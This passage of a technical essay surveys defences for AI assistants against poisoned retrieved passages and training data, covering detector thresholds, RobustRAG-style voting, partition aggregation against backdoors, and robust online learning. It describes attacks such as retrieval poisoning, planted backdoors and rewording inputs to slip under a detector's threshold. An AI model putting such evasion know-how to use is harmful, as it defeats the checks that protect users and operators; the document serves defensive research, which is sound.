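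Deterrence also requires attackers to have something to lose. On ClawHub, a caught attacker lost little more than a free account. If an attacker loses only 0.1 when caught and still gains 10 from success, the defender has to check 99% of inputs to make attacking unprofitable. Requiring verified identities or a deposit would raise the attacker's loss, so the defender could check a smaller share of inputs.

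### Randomised thresholds

The defender has to choose at random which inputs to check, because attackers would avoid checks they could predict. Randomising can also help a detector. Take the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and suppose that following a corrupted input causes a loss of 10 and ignoring a sound one causes a loss of 1.

| Policy | Average cost per sound input | Average cost per corrupted input |
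|---|---|---|
| Ignore flagged inputs | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Ignore all inputs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ignore flagged inputs and a random 49% of the others | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Randomising cuts the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.51. It helps because the attacker must set the rate before knowing which inputs the system will ignore. Randomising doesn't help when the rate is known, because the average of two policies' losses is never below the lower of the two. Van Binsbergen and Marx make the same point about decisions "against nature", where nobody responds to the choice.

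If the detector gives a continuous score, the operator can usually equalise the two losses by moving the threshold, without randomising. When many inputs share the same score, moving the threshold may not be enough, and the operator can randomise the decision at that score. The detectors in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) may choose at random when an input falls exactly on the threshold. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* computes a randomised rule that can be added to an existing neural network or decision tree. A system that randomises should store and reuse its decision for each text, or an attacker could resubmit the same text until it gets through.

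Defenders can also vary the threshold with the damage an attack would do. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies a water network whose attacker knows the detector's settings and picks the most damaging time to strike. A single threshold has to be strict enough for the worst hour, so it causes extra false alarms the rest of the day. In the paper's simulations, a threshold that became stricter at critical times reduced the defender's total loss. An agent's operator could likewise use a stricter threshold when the agent can make payments.

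### Decision-theoretic and game-theoretic settings

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan compared two ways of setting a fraud detector's threshold in *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004). Like the cost rule, decision theory takes the fraud rate as given and finds the threshold that costs least at that rate. Game theory accounts for fraudsters' responses to the threshold. The two researchers found that the game-theoretic threshold usually costs a firm less, because the decision-theoretic one is often too strict or too lax.

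The inspection game can show both errors. Suppose the defender checks every flagged input and no others, and the detector's scores for sound inputs and attacks follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. For each estimate of the attack rate, the cost rule gives these settings:

| Estimated attack rate | TPR | FPR | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 16% | −32 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 1.6% | −12 |
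| 0.025% | 20% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.05% | +5 |

At an estimated attack rate of 1%, the detector is much stricter than deterrence requires, and false alarms cause an average loss of 0.16 per input. Attacks then stop, so the next estimate is lower and the defender relaxes the threshold. Once the estimate falls below about 0.025%, attackers gain from attacking again. A game-theoretic defender would keep the true positive rate just above 20% even when there are no attacks, and the average loss from false alarms would be only about 0.002 per input.

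van Binsbergen and Marx object that an ordinary decision analysis can find the same answer if it makes the probability of an attack depend on the threshold. They also correct the solution to Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's game in which the firm moves first. In the corrected equilibrium, the firm makes the user exactly indifferent, and the user never commits fraud.

In the version where both sides move at once, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that decision theory costs the same or less if the two settings are close enough. They also acknowledge that the attacker's gains and losses are harder to estimate than the attack rate. If success gained the attacker 20 instead of 10, a TPR of 21% would no longer deter anyone, and each attempt would cost the defender about 79 on average. Raising the TPR to 50% as a margin against such errors costs only about 0.023 per input in false alarms, and it deters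 every attacker who would lose more by being caught than they would gain by succeeding.

This calculation must use the TPR for attacks written to evade the detector. In the model of Hu and colleagues, an attacker alters messages before the detector sees them and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If the detector isn't designed to account for these changes, its TPR falls exponentially as they grow, and reaches zero if there is no penalty. A detector designed to account for them catches more attacks, but fewer than if the attacker had not altered the messages.

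## Limiting the damage without knowing the rate

With a game-theoretic threshold, the operator doesn't have to estimate the attack rate but must estimate the attacker's gains and losses instead. Other defences combine several inputs so that a corrupted minority cannot control the result. For these, the operator needs only an upper bound on the number of corrupted inputs.

### The median and the breakdown point

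Suppose five sources give the length of a bridge as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 metres. The mean and the median are both 100. If an attacker changes the last figure to a million, the mean rises to about 200,000 but the median stays at 100. If the attacker changes the first figure to a million instead, the median moves to 101, which is still a figure from a sound source. The attacker must control three of the five sources to set the median to any value they choose.

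An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of corrupted inputs at which it still gives a meaningful answer. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single corrupted input can move it any distance. The median's is just under half, and no estimator can do better from the data alone, as Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) point out in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via $\ell_0$ Minimization* (2020) notes that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, also tolerates corruption of nearly half the inputs.

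Below the breakdown point, the damage is limited but not zero. If the sound values follow a bell curve and the attacker puts every corrupted value on the same side, a 10% corruption rate moves the median by 0.14 standard deviations, 40% by about 1, and 49% by about 2.

A language model that reads all its passages together has no such protection. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered the evidence given to a small Llama model, which was fooled 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. Adding clean passages does not solve the problem. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), the most robust system had about 2,600 clean passages and one poisoned document, and the attack still succeeded on roughly a quarter of the answerable questions.

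### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, brought voting to retrieved text with a method called RobustRAG:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. Have the language model answer the question from each group separately, or reply that it doesn't know.
3. Combine the answers. For multiple-choice questions, this is a simple vote.

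The model reads each group separately, so a corrupted passage can change only its own group's answer. Researchers can then certify a result, which means proving that no attack with a given number of corrupted passages would change it.

Suppose the top ten passages are retrieved for a question about the highest mountain. Seven say Everest, including the three ranked lowest, two say K2 and one gives no answer. Each passage an attacker injects pushes the lowest-ranked remaining one out of the top ten.

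| Injected passages | Sound votes left, Everest to K2 | Lead | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 to 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 to 2 | 2 | No |

With three injected passages, the attacker can give K2 five votes to Everest's four. The result is certain whenever the lead among the remaining sound passages exceeds the number of injected ones. The number of injected passages is needed to certify the result but not to take the vote.

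Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough of the answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. At the default setting, when six to ten passages produce an answer, a keyword has to occur in at least two of the answers. One corrupted passage therefore can't introduce a keyword by itself, but two can. Another version has the model read each group of passages separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. No probability exceeds 1, which limits how much each corrupted group can change the total.

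Xiang and colleagues mostly assumed one corrupted passage in ten. On multiple-choice news questions, certified accuracy was 69% to 71%. On short-answer news questions, the keyword version reached 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy, while an undefended system reached 69% and had no certified accuracy. Against two actual attacks, the keyword version still answered 72% correctly, far above its certified 38%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

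Only useful passages can offset corrupted ones. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that only 19% to 31% of the pages Google returned for three question collections contained the right answer word for word. If three of ten passages are useful and the others give no answer, three corrupted passages are enough for a tie.

### Successors to RobustRAG

Several later methods try to remove the corrupted passages and then let the model read the rest together. Shen and colleagues have the model answer from each passage separately, test every pair of answers for contradictions, and keep the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, they keep the one with higher-ranked passages. They acknowledge that a passage could lead the model to a harmless answer when read alone and a harmful one when read with others.

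*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model, and keeps the passages whose changes are closest to the geometric median. Replacing the geometric median with the mean raised attack success more than changing any other component.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The method retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and chooses the set whose embedding is closest to a majority of the others. The model then receives a weighted average of the three chosen passages' embeddings instead of their text.

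| Method | Corrupted passages in the main tests | Corruption its guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 1 of 10 | Fewer than the lead |
| ReliabilityRAG | 1 of 10 | At most a fifth |
| RAGSentinel | 1 of 10 | Less than half, if corrupted passages stand out |
| PRA-RAG | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8, if corrupted passages stand out |

Tan and colleagues describe their setting as 20% poisoned, but round down to one passage in eight. With one corrupted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. A unanimous vote over eight separate passages would withstand three corrupted ones. The certificate is also weaker, because it limits how far an attack can move the embedding and does not show that the answer is right. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have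 no similarity.

The newer methods do reduce attack success further. With Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage in ten, Quan and colleagues measured:

| | Natural Questions: accuracy | Attacker's answer | HotpotQA: accuracy | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53% | 40% | 38% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 69% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 63% | 4% | 63% | 9% |

In Tan and colleagues' own tests on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer on 3% of questions, compared with 24% for RobustRAG. However, it answered only 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

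All of these defences weaken as more passages are corrupted. RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer less than 14% of the time when two of ten passages were poisoned, but once about four were poisoned, it gave that answer more often than the right one. Shen and colleagues replaced irrelevant passages with relevant ones, then attacked the four lowest-ranked of ten passages. In that test, accuracy was about 52% with their method and 26% with RobustRAG.

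They also tested a version that samples pairs from fifty passages and gives each passage 10% less weight than the one above it. It performed well when the 20 lowest-ranked passages were corrupted, but those together carry less than 4% of the weight. An attacker who held the top four places would have 35% of the weight, and most of the sampled pairs would contain a corrupted passage. Weighting by rank therefore helps only if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results.

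### Random errors and targeted attacks

Voting works very well against independent errors. If each of ten passages has a 1% chance of being corrupted, five or more are corrupted only about 2 times in 100 million.

| Corruption rate | At least one of ten corrupted | At least five of ten corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.000002% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 89% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 99% | 37% |

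An attacker can concentrate corrupted texts on chosen questions rather than rely on chance. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, and nearly all of them reached the model. If the attacker targets few questions, the average corruption rate stays very low, but the vote can still fail on every targeted question.

Retrieving more passages means the attacker has to plant more, but planting them is easy. A better approach is to give each independent publisher one vote, however many passages it supplies, so that the attacker has to control several publishers. Even this fails if reliable publishers copy from the same corrupted page.

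### Voting over training data

The same idea works for training. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, which turns the example's content into a number. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

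One poisoned example can turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the result is safe as long as the number of poisoned examples is below about half the lead. If 620 of 1,000 models choose one class and 380 another, the lead is 240, and fewer than 120 poisoned examples can't change the result. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect when the training data is clean.

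Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs. Splitting the training data into more parts allows more votes but gives each model less data to learn from, and photographs take more data to learn than digits. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using each part to train several models.

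To get a full guarantee, the developer of a large language model would have to replace it with many much smaller ones. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Guaranteeing safety against that many would take more than 500 models, even if they all agreed. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens were split among them, each model would train on about half a billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the whole corpus is enough for one with 13 billion.

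This guarantee assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model, which is far too pessimistic for that backdoor. With 20 parts, 250 documents would come to 12 or 13 per part, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. If each part needs 250, an attacker would need 2,750 documents to take over 11 of the 20 models. The attacker would also have to work out which part each document will go to, so the developer should keep the hash function secret.

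*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a defense that splits the data among 20 models, which then vote on each word. The attack manipulated 10% of the preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in post-training. In one case, on a model with about a billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.5%. About 10% of each model's data was still poisoned, but each model saw only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, so the result is consistent with the number of poisoned examples mattering more than their share. The operator has to run all 20 models to produce each word.

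### Estimators that need no corruption level

A vote works without knowledge of the corruption level, but many other robust estimators take an upper limit on it as a setting. Setting the limit too high makes the estimate less accurate than it could be, and setting it too low may make the estimate completely wrong. Jain and colleagues avoid having to choose the limit by running the algorithm at several settings and comparing the results.

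Suppose an algorithm estimates an average and guarantees a certain margin of error as long as the true corruption level is no higher than the setting:

| Setting | Estimate | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 42 to 58 |
| 20% | 53 | 49 to 57 |
| 10% | 54 | 52 to 56 |
| 5% | 60 | 59 to 61 |

If the true level is 8%, the first three guarantees hold, so the true average lies in all three ranges. The operator looks for the lowest setting whose range has a point in common with the ranges of all higher settings. Here that setting is 10%, because the range for 5% does not overlap the range for 10%. The operator can then choose any value from 52 to 56. Its error is at most 4, twice the margin the algorithm guarantees at a setting of 10%.

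Jain and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice the margin for the true level, plus a small allowance for the gaps between settings. No method that uses only these estimates and margins can guarantee a factor below two. When it is hard to find a point common to all the ranges, a simpler version compares the estimates in pairs and gives a factor of three. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) cites related work showing that many robust algorithms can work without a known level.

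Some algorithms are not sensitive to the assumed corruption rate. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost identically throughout, but one did worse when the assumed rate was too low.

These results concern estimating a quantity, and they still require the true level of corruption to be below the breakdown point. The method can also fail when a second quantity is unknown, such as how much sound inputs vary. Suppose 90% of readings are 0 and 10% are 21. The average is 2.1 if all the readings are sound, but 0 if the 21s are corrupted, and more readings of the same kind would not show which is the case. An assistant faces a similar problem when sources disagree, because honest sources disagree too.

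### When corrupted inputs are the majority

Suppose K2 is the answer in six of ten passages and Everest is the answer in the other four. Either group could be the corrupted one. The passages are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the passages can be right in both. Once corrupted inputs can be the majority, the operator needs information from outside the passages.

When most of the passages may be corrupted, the best guaranteed result is a short list of candidate answers. If at least 20% of the passages are sound and give the same answer, at most five answers can have that much support, and one of them is right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies such lists and the use of a small trusted sample to extract accurate information from a much larger untrusted set.

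The trusted sample can be small because it is only used to choose between a few candidates. Suppose a developer has five models, of which one is 90% accurate and the others are at most 60% accurate. By a standard bound, about 100 trusted examples are enough to identify the good one with 95% confidence, however large the untrusted training set was. One signed contract may be enough to settle a question about a supplier's bank details.

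The trusted sample has to cover whatever the attacker changed. A model with a backdoor can answer all 100 trusted examples correctly if none contains the trigger, and a publisher that answers every test question honestly may still lie about a different question that an attacker targets. When the passages are evenly split, the model can also use what it knew before reading them to choose between the answers, but only if it already knew the fact in question.

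### The price on clean inputs

Separating the passages loses information even when nobody attacks. Shen and colleagues measured the loss with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages:

| No attack | Undefended | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news questions), accuracy | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 66.6% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |

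RobustRAG's performance drops most on biographies, where a good answer combines details from many passages. ReliabilityRAG's performance drops little because the model reads all the remaining passages together.

Questions that need several passages have the same problem. To find out where a film's director was born, the assistant may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace, and neither answers the question alone. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG was 55% to 57% accurate without an attack, compared with 71% to 76% for undefended systems. Tan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with Mistral-7B and a loss of 11 points with Vicuna-7B.

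Larger groups can help, but they leave fewer votes. For ten passages in random order, two of which the question requires:

| Passages per group | Groups | Corrupted groups a unanimous vote survives | Chance that both needed passages share a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 44% |

Even if both passages land in the same group, that may be the only group with an answer, and one corrupted passage is then enough to tie the vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. The final answer is safe only if all of those votes are.

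Whether RobustRAG is worth the accuracy it loses when there is no attack depends on how many questions attackers target. In Quan and colleagues' HotpotQA test with Mistral-7B, the undefended system was right on 73% of questions without an attack and 38% with one, while RobustRAG was right on 57% in both cases. Judged by accuracy alone, RobustRAG is better only if attackers target more than about 46% of questions. If a right answer scores 1 point, the attacker's answer scores −10 and any other mistake scores 0, that threshold falls to about 5%.

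## Making performance fall gradually when the assumed rate is wrong

RobustRAG loses some accuracy on every question to limit the damage on the few that attackers target. A policy tuned to a low assumed corruption rate, by contrast, does well while the assumption holds but may do very badly when it doesn't. A branch of computer science called algorithms with predictions studies how to benefit from an assumption while limiting the loss if it is wrong. The algorithm receives a prediction of unknown accuracy.

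Researchers measure an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. They look for three properties:

- Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is right.
- Robustness is the worst ratio when the prediction may be wrong by any amount.
- Smoothness is how gradually the ratio worsens as the prediction error grows.

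### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. This costs at most 19, which is less than twice the best possible cost. A skier who trusts a forecast completely buys on the first day if it predicts ten days or more, and otherwise always rents. This gives the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right, but if the forecast is for a short season and the skier ends up skiing for 100 days, the skier pays 100 instead of 10.

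*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) adds a trust setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. The skier buys on day λb if the forecast is for b days or more, and on day b/λ if it is for fewer, where b is the purchase price. With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 or day 20, respectively.

| Forecast | Actual season | Best possible cost | Full trust | No forecast | λ = 0.5 |
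|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 days | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Long | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Short | 15 days | 10 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Short | 100 days | 10 | 100 | 19 | 29 |

If a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays at most λb in rent and then b for the skis, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If that forecast is wrong, the worst case is that the season ends on the day the skier buys. The skier has then paid up to (1 + λ)b when λb would have been enough, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. A wrong forecast of a short season has the same limit, because the skier pays up to b/λ in rent and then b for the skis when b would have been enough. For λ = 0.5, the two limits are 1.5 and 3. The worst ratios in the table, 1.4 and 2.9, are slightly lower because the skier buys at the start of the day.

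Between these extremes, Kumar and colleagues prove that

ratio ≤ 1 + λ + error / ((1 − λ) × best possible cost)

where the error is the number of days by which the forecast is wrong. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, replace the factor 1/(1 − λ) with 1 + λ, which is smaller. With λ = 0.5 and a best possible cost of 10, an error of two days then allows a ratio of at most 1.8, and the limit reaches 3 at an error of ten days.

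More trust makes the worst case much worse. At λ = 0.1, the guarantees are 1.1 and 11. When skis are expensive, no deterministic rule can improve one guarantee without weakening the other. Kumar and colleagues show that choosing the purchase day at random improves both. At λ = 0.5, their randomised rule has guarantees of about 1.27 and 2.54 when the skis cost many times the daily rent. In *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) recommend a low λ for someone confident in the predictions and a higher one for someone averse to risk.

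### When a tiny error costs as much as a large one

In some other problems, the best combination of consistency and robustness comes with almost no smoothness. Suppose a seller receives offers between 1 and 100, one at a time, and must accept or reject each one for good. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least 10 is sure to get at least 10% of the highest offer. Given a prediction of the highest offer, a 2021 algorithm can guarantee 20% if the prediction is right and 5% if it is wrong. No deterministic algorithm can raise one of these figures without lowering the other.

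At these settings, the algorithm waits for an offer of 20 whenever the prediction is 20 or more. If the prediction is 20 and the highest offer is also 20, the seller gets 20. If the highest offer is only 19.99, the seller rejects it and may have to accept 1. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can reduce its result to the robustness guarantee, and they prove that this one is.

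One fix is to choose the threshold at random. If the seller draws it from a range of about 12 to 20, a small error no longer determines the whole outcome, but both guarantees fall by about a fifth. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) presents a fix that keeps both guarantees. In the 2021 algorithm, the threshold rises slowly to 7.4 as the prediction approaches 20, and then jumps to 20. In the 2025 version, it keeps rising slowly and reaches 20 only at a prediction of 100, so a seller with a prediction of 20 accepts the offer of 19.99. If the prediction is wrong by a factor of two, the seller still gets at least 10% of the highest offer. The guarantee falls to its minimum of 5% when the prediction is wrong by a factor of four.

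This repair isn't always possible. If the seller can sell in portions, every algorithm with the best combination of consistency and robustness is brittle, according to a 2024 result that Benomar and colleagues cite. The seller then has to weaken one of those guarantees to get smoothness. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) redefines consistency to cover every prediction within a chosen margin of the truth.

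### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

A forecast can also be a probability distribution. Suppose skis cost 100, and the forecast gives equal chances to a season of 5 days and one of 300. The best plan is to rent for five days and buy on the sixth if the season continues. But if the short seasons last six days instead of five, the skier buys skis and uses them for only one day.

| Average cost | Short seasons last 5 days | Short seasons last 6 days |
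|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 6, the best plan for the forecast | 55 | 105 |
| Wait another ten days before buying | 60 | 60.5 |
| Best plan for the true distribution | 55 | 56 |

The main idea in Cui and Dinitz's *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) is to wait before buying. Their algorithm finds the best purchase day for the forecast and adds √b days, which is ten days here. To guard against forecasts that would have the skier rent for far too long, it also finds the day after which the forecast gives at most a 1/√b chance of more skiing. If that day comes before the best purchase day, the skier buys √b days after it instead.

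Let η be the earth mover's distance between the forecast and the true distribution, which is the average number of days by which probability has to move to turn one into the other. In the example, half the probability moves by one day, so η is 0.5. Leaving out constants, Cui and Dinitz prove that the extra cost over the best plan for the true distribution is at most

the smaller of √b × max(η, 1) and b log b

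The skier doesn't need to know η. Earlier work achieved smaller losses but assumed the skier knew it. Cui and Dinitz also proved that any algorithm whose extra cost is only about √b when the forecast is right must lose about b log b for some wrong forecasts.

### From skis to trust policies

Suppose an operator can pay 1 to check each input from a publisher, or pay 10 to vet the publisher once and stop checking. If the operator doesn't know how many inputs will arrive, this is the ski rental problem, and the theorem holds with a forecast of the number of inputs. This assumes that the vetting never expires, which is doubtful for a web page that an attacker may change later.

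For most other trust policies, the results are only an analogy. In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that no such guarantee covers a language model's output without a new model and proof. Guarantees for separate components also don't simply combine. A retriever and a detector may each have a proven ratio, but the retriever changes which inputs the detector receives, so the two ratios alone don't determine a ratio for the whole system.

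The straight lines from the second section already make performance change somewhat gradually. Switching between policies at an estimated rate is also fairly safe, because the two policies score the same at the switching point. In the running example, if the true rate is two percentage points away from the first switching point, choosing the wrong policy lowers the score by only 0.02 points per question.

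Performance can drop suddenly at a hard threshold, and attackers can aim for that threshold. Suppose an agent automatically pays invoices of up to $10,000 if its detector puts the probability of fraud below 1%, and sends all others to a person. An attacker who can reword a false invoice to lower that probability from 1.1% to 0.9% can steal the full $10,000. If the automatic limit instead falls steadily from $10,000 at a probability of 0% to nothing at 2%, the same rewording raises the limit only from $4,500 to $5,500. The gradual limit imitates the repair by Benomar and colleagues, but their theorem doesn't cover it. It also sends more legitimate invoices to a person, and it doesn't help against an attacker who can lower the probability to zero.

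Another option is to follow outside advice only part of the time. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each piece of guidance is bad with a fixed probability, much like a corruption rate, and an adversary chooses the bad guidance. The method follows each piece of guidance with probability τ (tau) and otherwise uses an ordinary algorithm that ignores it. The paper proves guarantees for caching, where a computer must choose which page to discard when its fast memory is full. For a memory of 100 pages, the guaranteed ratio without guidance is about 10.4. With τ = 0.5, it is 4 if all the guidance is good and 20.7 if all of it is bad.

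These guarantees hold for every stretch of the sequence, so an algorithm doesn't need to estimate the rate of bad guidance early on and rely on that estimate later. If an attacker chooses when the guidance is bad, only the guarantee for entirely bad guidance applies, because the others assume the timing is random.

Following advice half the time halves the average loss from bad advice, but it doesn't limit the largest loss. Zhao and colleagues note that, more generally, mixing in a policy with unlimited losses leaves the mixture's losses unlimited too. Capping what one input can trigger does limit losses. If no single web page can cause a payment of more than $100, ten corrupted pages can cost at most $1,000. The same calculation holds at any corruption rate, provided the attacker cannot get around the cap by splitting one instruction over many pages.

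Checks are most valuable before an action that the system can't undo. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a safeguard works only while the action is still reversible, and a label that arrives afterwards can only improve later decisions. The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. In the second section's example, where a check costs 0.2 and the harm is 10, the assistant could follow an input unchecked only if it was at least 98% likely to be sound. If the damage is permanent and the harm is 1,000, that threshold rises to 99.98%. Waiting can serve as a check that takes little effort, for example when a company holds a change of bank details for a few days so that the real supplier has time to object. This resembles Cui and Dinitz's delayed purchase, but only by analogy.

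### Learning which policy works

A system can also adjust its trust as outcomes arrive. In *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions*, Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022) present an algorithm that switches between following advice and using a safe fallback, for problems where changing decisions is penalized. They prove that, in their general setting, an algorithm with no memory of earlier rounds cannot benefit from untrusted advice. They also found cases where no deterministic algorithm can both come close to the best result when the advice is good and keep its loss within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible when the advice is bad.

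The best-known method for learning from outcomes is Hedge, a form of the weighted-majority method. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to papers by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997). For trust policies, it works as follows:

1. Give each of K policies the same weight.
2. For each input, pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
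3. When the outcome is known, work out the loss that each policy would have had, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiply each policy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is now the learning rate.

Regret here is static regret, measured against the single policy that did best over the whole period. For T inputs and η = √(8 ln K / T), *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound

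regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2)

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can have a worst-case bound that grows more slowly with T and K.

With the three policies in the running example and 10,000 questions, the learning rate is about 0.03 and the regret is at most 74 for scores between 0 and 1. The example's scores run from −1 to +1, which doubles the bound to 148 points in total, or 0.015 per question. If 2% of passages are corrupted, the assistant scores at least about 0.945 on average, compared with 0.96 for "always follow". If 90% are corrupted, it scores at least about 0.185, compared with 0.20 for "own knowledge". It doesn't need an estimate of the corruption rate in either case.

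Hedge reacts slowly if the corruption rate changes partway through. After 1,000 questions at a rate of 2%, "always follow" has about 71% of the weight, "follow unless flagged" has 29%, and "own knowledge" has almost none. If the rate then jumps to 90%, "follow unless flagged" overtakes "always follow" after about 70 questions, but "own knowledge", which is now the best policy, takes about 4,900 questions to overtake both. The bound on static regret still holds, but a rate that changes like this requires the tracking methods from an earlier section.

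### When the feedback is corrupted or missing

Hedge needs the loss of every policy after every input, but an assistant often sees only the result of what it did. If it ignores a passage, nobody may ever find out whether the passage was right. A reliable source then cannot regain its reputation once the assistant has stopped using it.

Random checks can provide the missing outcomes. Suppose the operator checks a random 5% of inputs, whether or not the assistant follows them, and updates the weights only after those checks. A check that reveals the right answer lets the operator score all three policies. The bound on regret grows by a factor of √(1/0.05), or about 4.5, from 0.015 to 0.066 points per question in the example.

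Without such checks, the problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, such as sources, and sees only the reward from that option. An attacker may falsify the rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud, in which a bot makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular.

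Standard bandit algorithms try every option for a short time and then drop those that look worse, so an attacker who corrupts a few early rewards can make them drop the best option for good. To prevent this, Lykouris and colleagues run several learners in parallel. The slower ones make only a small share of the choices, so they receive only a small share of the corrupted rewards, and they can overrule the faster ones. Let C be the total corruption, meaning the largest change to any option's reward in each round, added over all rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance, and its regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that this growth is essentially unavoidable for an algorithm that performs as well as possible when there is no corruption.

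Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the loss with a simpler algorithm. It works in periods that get longer and longer, chooses options according to their results in the previous period only, and still tries the apparently bad ones a few times in every period. No option is ever out for good, and false rewards from earlier periods have little lasting effect. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds on regret are

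Lykouris and colleagues: K × C × Σ(1/Δ)

Gupta and colleagues: K × C + Σ(1/Δ)

where Δ is the gap between an option's average reward and the best option's, and the sums cover all the other options. With three sources, two of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a total corruption of 100, these come to 6,000 and 320.

The constants matter in practice. With the values used in Gupta and colleagues' proof, a run of a million inputs with three sources and 99% confidence would start with a period of about 33,000 inputs. The bounds help only when corruption is limited. If a source turns bad halfway through and stays bad, C may be as large as T/2, and K × C then exceeds the largest possible loss.

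### Sources that earn trust first

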